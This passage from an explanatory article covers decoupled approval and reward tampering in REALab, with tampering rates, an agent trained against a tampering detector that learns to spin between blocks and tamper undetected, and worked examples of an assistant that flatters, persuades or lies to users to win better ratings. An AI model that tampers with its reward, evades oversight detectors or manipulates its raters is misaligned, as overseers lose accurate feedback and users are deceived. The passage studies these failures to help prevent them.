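| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
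| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent with secure reward gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate reflects accidental collisions. The decoupled policy gradient matched that rate. Most of the improvement over standard training came from approval and myopia, which cut tampering from 78% to 18% without decoupling. The agents trained on ordinary approval gathered apples as intended, but when their route passed a register, they picked it up, threw it to get a high reading and went back to the apples. They never went out of their way to reach one, which is expected of myopic agents.

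Each figure is the average of two training runs, measured over 5,000 episodes. Tampering rates varied by less than three percentage points between runs, except for standard training, where they varied by 20 points over three runs. Returns varied by less than 1. The drop in tampering from 18% to 6% is therefore larger than the variation between runs, but the rise in return from 13.4 to 13.7 is not.

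In a second task, where the agent collected good objects and avoided bad ones, decoupling made no visible difference. Ordinary and decoupled approval agents all tampered in 1–3% of episodes, compared with 68% for standard training. The evaluator in this task had learned to disapprove of tampering, while the one in Unlock Door was indifferent to it. So decoupling helped when tampering was on the route to the goal and the evaluator didn't penalize it.

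The evaluator in these experiments was the value network of the agent with secure reward, not a person. That network had already learned the task from true rewards and could score every possible action at every step. The experiments therefore leave out the hardest practical problem, which is how to get accurate approval.

Uesato and colleagues point out that the registers also don't quite fit the theory, since some actions in REALab can raise the feedback about themselves. Decoupled approval worked anyway. But a displaced block shifts the numbers written later whichever action they concern, so a register, unlike a person, can't acquire a lasting preference for one kind of action.

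### The agent that got past the detector

Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to detect tampering, using labelled examples of tampering and honest behaviour. The agent lost reward in proportion to the network's estimated probability of tampering, and the episode ended if that probability passed 0.5. The detector seemed excellent when they tried it on a standard agent that was not in its training data, because it caught every episode with tampering.

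Then they trained a new agent against the detector. The ordinary tampering agent had moved a single block into position. The new agent learned to spin between the two blocks and nudge each a little at a time. It took longer to learn to tamper, but by the end 46% of its episodes contained tampering that never triggered the detector, and its return was 1.2.

A detector would be enough if it had no blind spots for the agent to find. If it has any, the agent still has an incentive to tamper, and now also a reason to do it in ways that are harder to detect. The same detector did reduce accidental tampering. When the agent had secure reward, adding the penalty cut tampering from 6% to 2%, and no episode ended early. Uesato and colleagues therefore suggest combining detectors with an algorithm that gives the agent no reason to look for gaps. Designers can also keep the detector out of training and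 use it to decide whether to deploy the finished system. This fails if the detector catches tampering early and training continues until the detector no longer catches it.

### From registers to people

Uesato and colleagues open with the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks how satisfied its user is and could learn to make the user easier to satisfy. They don't work out which ways of influencing a user would fit their assumption. One could extrapolate an answer from the formula, but nobody has tested the theory on people.

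A user who becomes more generous in general fits the assumption. Suppose the budget assistant's praise puts the user in a good mood that adds 2 to every rating. The user then rates both a candid report and a report that omits the overdraft 2 points higher, so the assistant gains nothing from the praise. A threat to hold back the bills unless every rating is 10 doesn't fit, because the 10 replaces the user's judgment instead of adding to it. Those ratings don't favour threats over anything else, but they are useless for training.

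A user also doesn't fit if the assistant has persuaded them that this kind of reply is good, and their ratings can then favour the wrong replies. Suppose the user would normally give a candid report 7 and a cheerful, incomplete one 4. After months of cheerful reports, the user prefers them and gives the candid report 5 and the cheerful one 9. If a share $x$ of the feedback comes from persuaded users, the candid report averages $7 - 2x$ and the cheerful one $4 + 5x$, so decoupled training favours cheerful reports once $x$ passes 3/7, or about 43%.

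The threshold applies to the share of feedback that comes from persuaded users, which can be much larger than the share of replies that persuade them. If one reply in a hundred persuades a user and the effect lasts for the next 60 replies, about 45% of the feedback comes from persuaded users ($1 - 0.99^{60}$). An assistant that almost never manipulates anyone could therefore cross the threshold, provided the effect lasts and the assistant doesn't treat persuaded users differently.

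Lies can do the same without changing what the user wants, because a false belief changes how the user ranks actions that the assistant hasn't taken. If the assistant has falsely told the user that the overdraft is paid off, the user will give a low rating to moving money into that account and a high rating to booking a holiday.

Language models raise a further difficulty, because asking a person about a reply usually means showing it to them. A robot can ask about pushing a block without pushing it, but a reply has most of its effect by being read, and the evaluator has to read it to judge it. A reply that argues persuasively for a wrong conclusion misleads the evaluator about that very reply, whatever the assistant said to anyone beforehand, so the corruption in the formula depends directly on $k$. Wen and colleagues' raters judged replies from earlier exchanges that had not affected them,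 and the trained model's replies still led them into more errors.

Hahm and colleagues found that a habit can spread through preference data simply because the model's better replies contain it. Decoupled approval does not protect against this, because an independently drawn query comes from the same policy and would carry the same habit.

Ordinary RLHF may already handle the corruption that decoupled approval handles best. When a rater compares two replies side by side, a good mood raises their opinion of both, and the reward model learns only the difference. If so, decoupling would help most where users score replies separately, as with thumbs-up ratings or marks out of ten, and in long conversations where one reply affects the ratings of later ones.

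### What the evaluator has to supply

Decoupled approval requires more of the evaluator than ordinary rating does, because the evaluator judges an action the agent didn't take and has to imagine what would have followed instead of seeing what happened. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this may be harder. For example, a user can check a finished budget, but a user who is told "the assistant might instead have moved the savings into a two-year bond" has to work out the consequences alone.

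The theory also assumes that the action with the highest approval from the evaluator is the best one in the long run. Training follows $\delta$, the evaluator's uncorrupted approval, so it would still reward the loan whose clause the user doesn't understand.

Even an expert can give the wrong kind of approval. The simulated evaluator scored each action as if ideal play would follow it, but Uesato and colleagues say that approval should reflect what the agent itself would do next. For example, a good accountant might approve of starting a complicated tax claim because a good accountant would finish it correctly, even though this assistant would make mistakes halfway through. That approval would teach the assistant to start the claim. But approval based on what the assistant itself would do next has to change as the assistant improves, which is an unnatural thing to ask of a person.

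The amount of feedback needed is another problem. The REALab agents trained for about 100 million steps, and a person giving one rating a second would need more than three years without a break to supply that many. Uesato and colleagues point to other approval-based methods that learned an Atari bowling game and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, so the number could fall substantially. They also think people would find larger actions, such as where a robot should go, easier to judge than the movements of its motors. But larger actions leave more room for tampering within a single action, which makes decoupling more necessary.

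Nobody appears to have published a test of decoupled approval with language models or human raters. The central assumption would be fairly easy to check without training a model. Researchers could have some people talk to a flattering assistant and others to a plain one, then ask everyone to rate the same set of replies, some flattering and some not. If flattery raised every rating by about the same amount, the assumption would be a reasonable approximation for that kind of influence. If it mainly raised the ratings of flattering replies, researchers could use the size of the difference to estimate how common flattery has to be before decoupled training starts to favour it.
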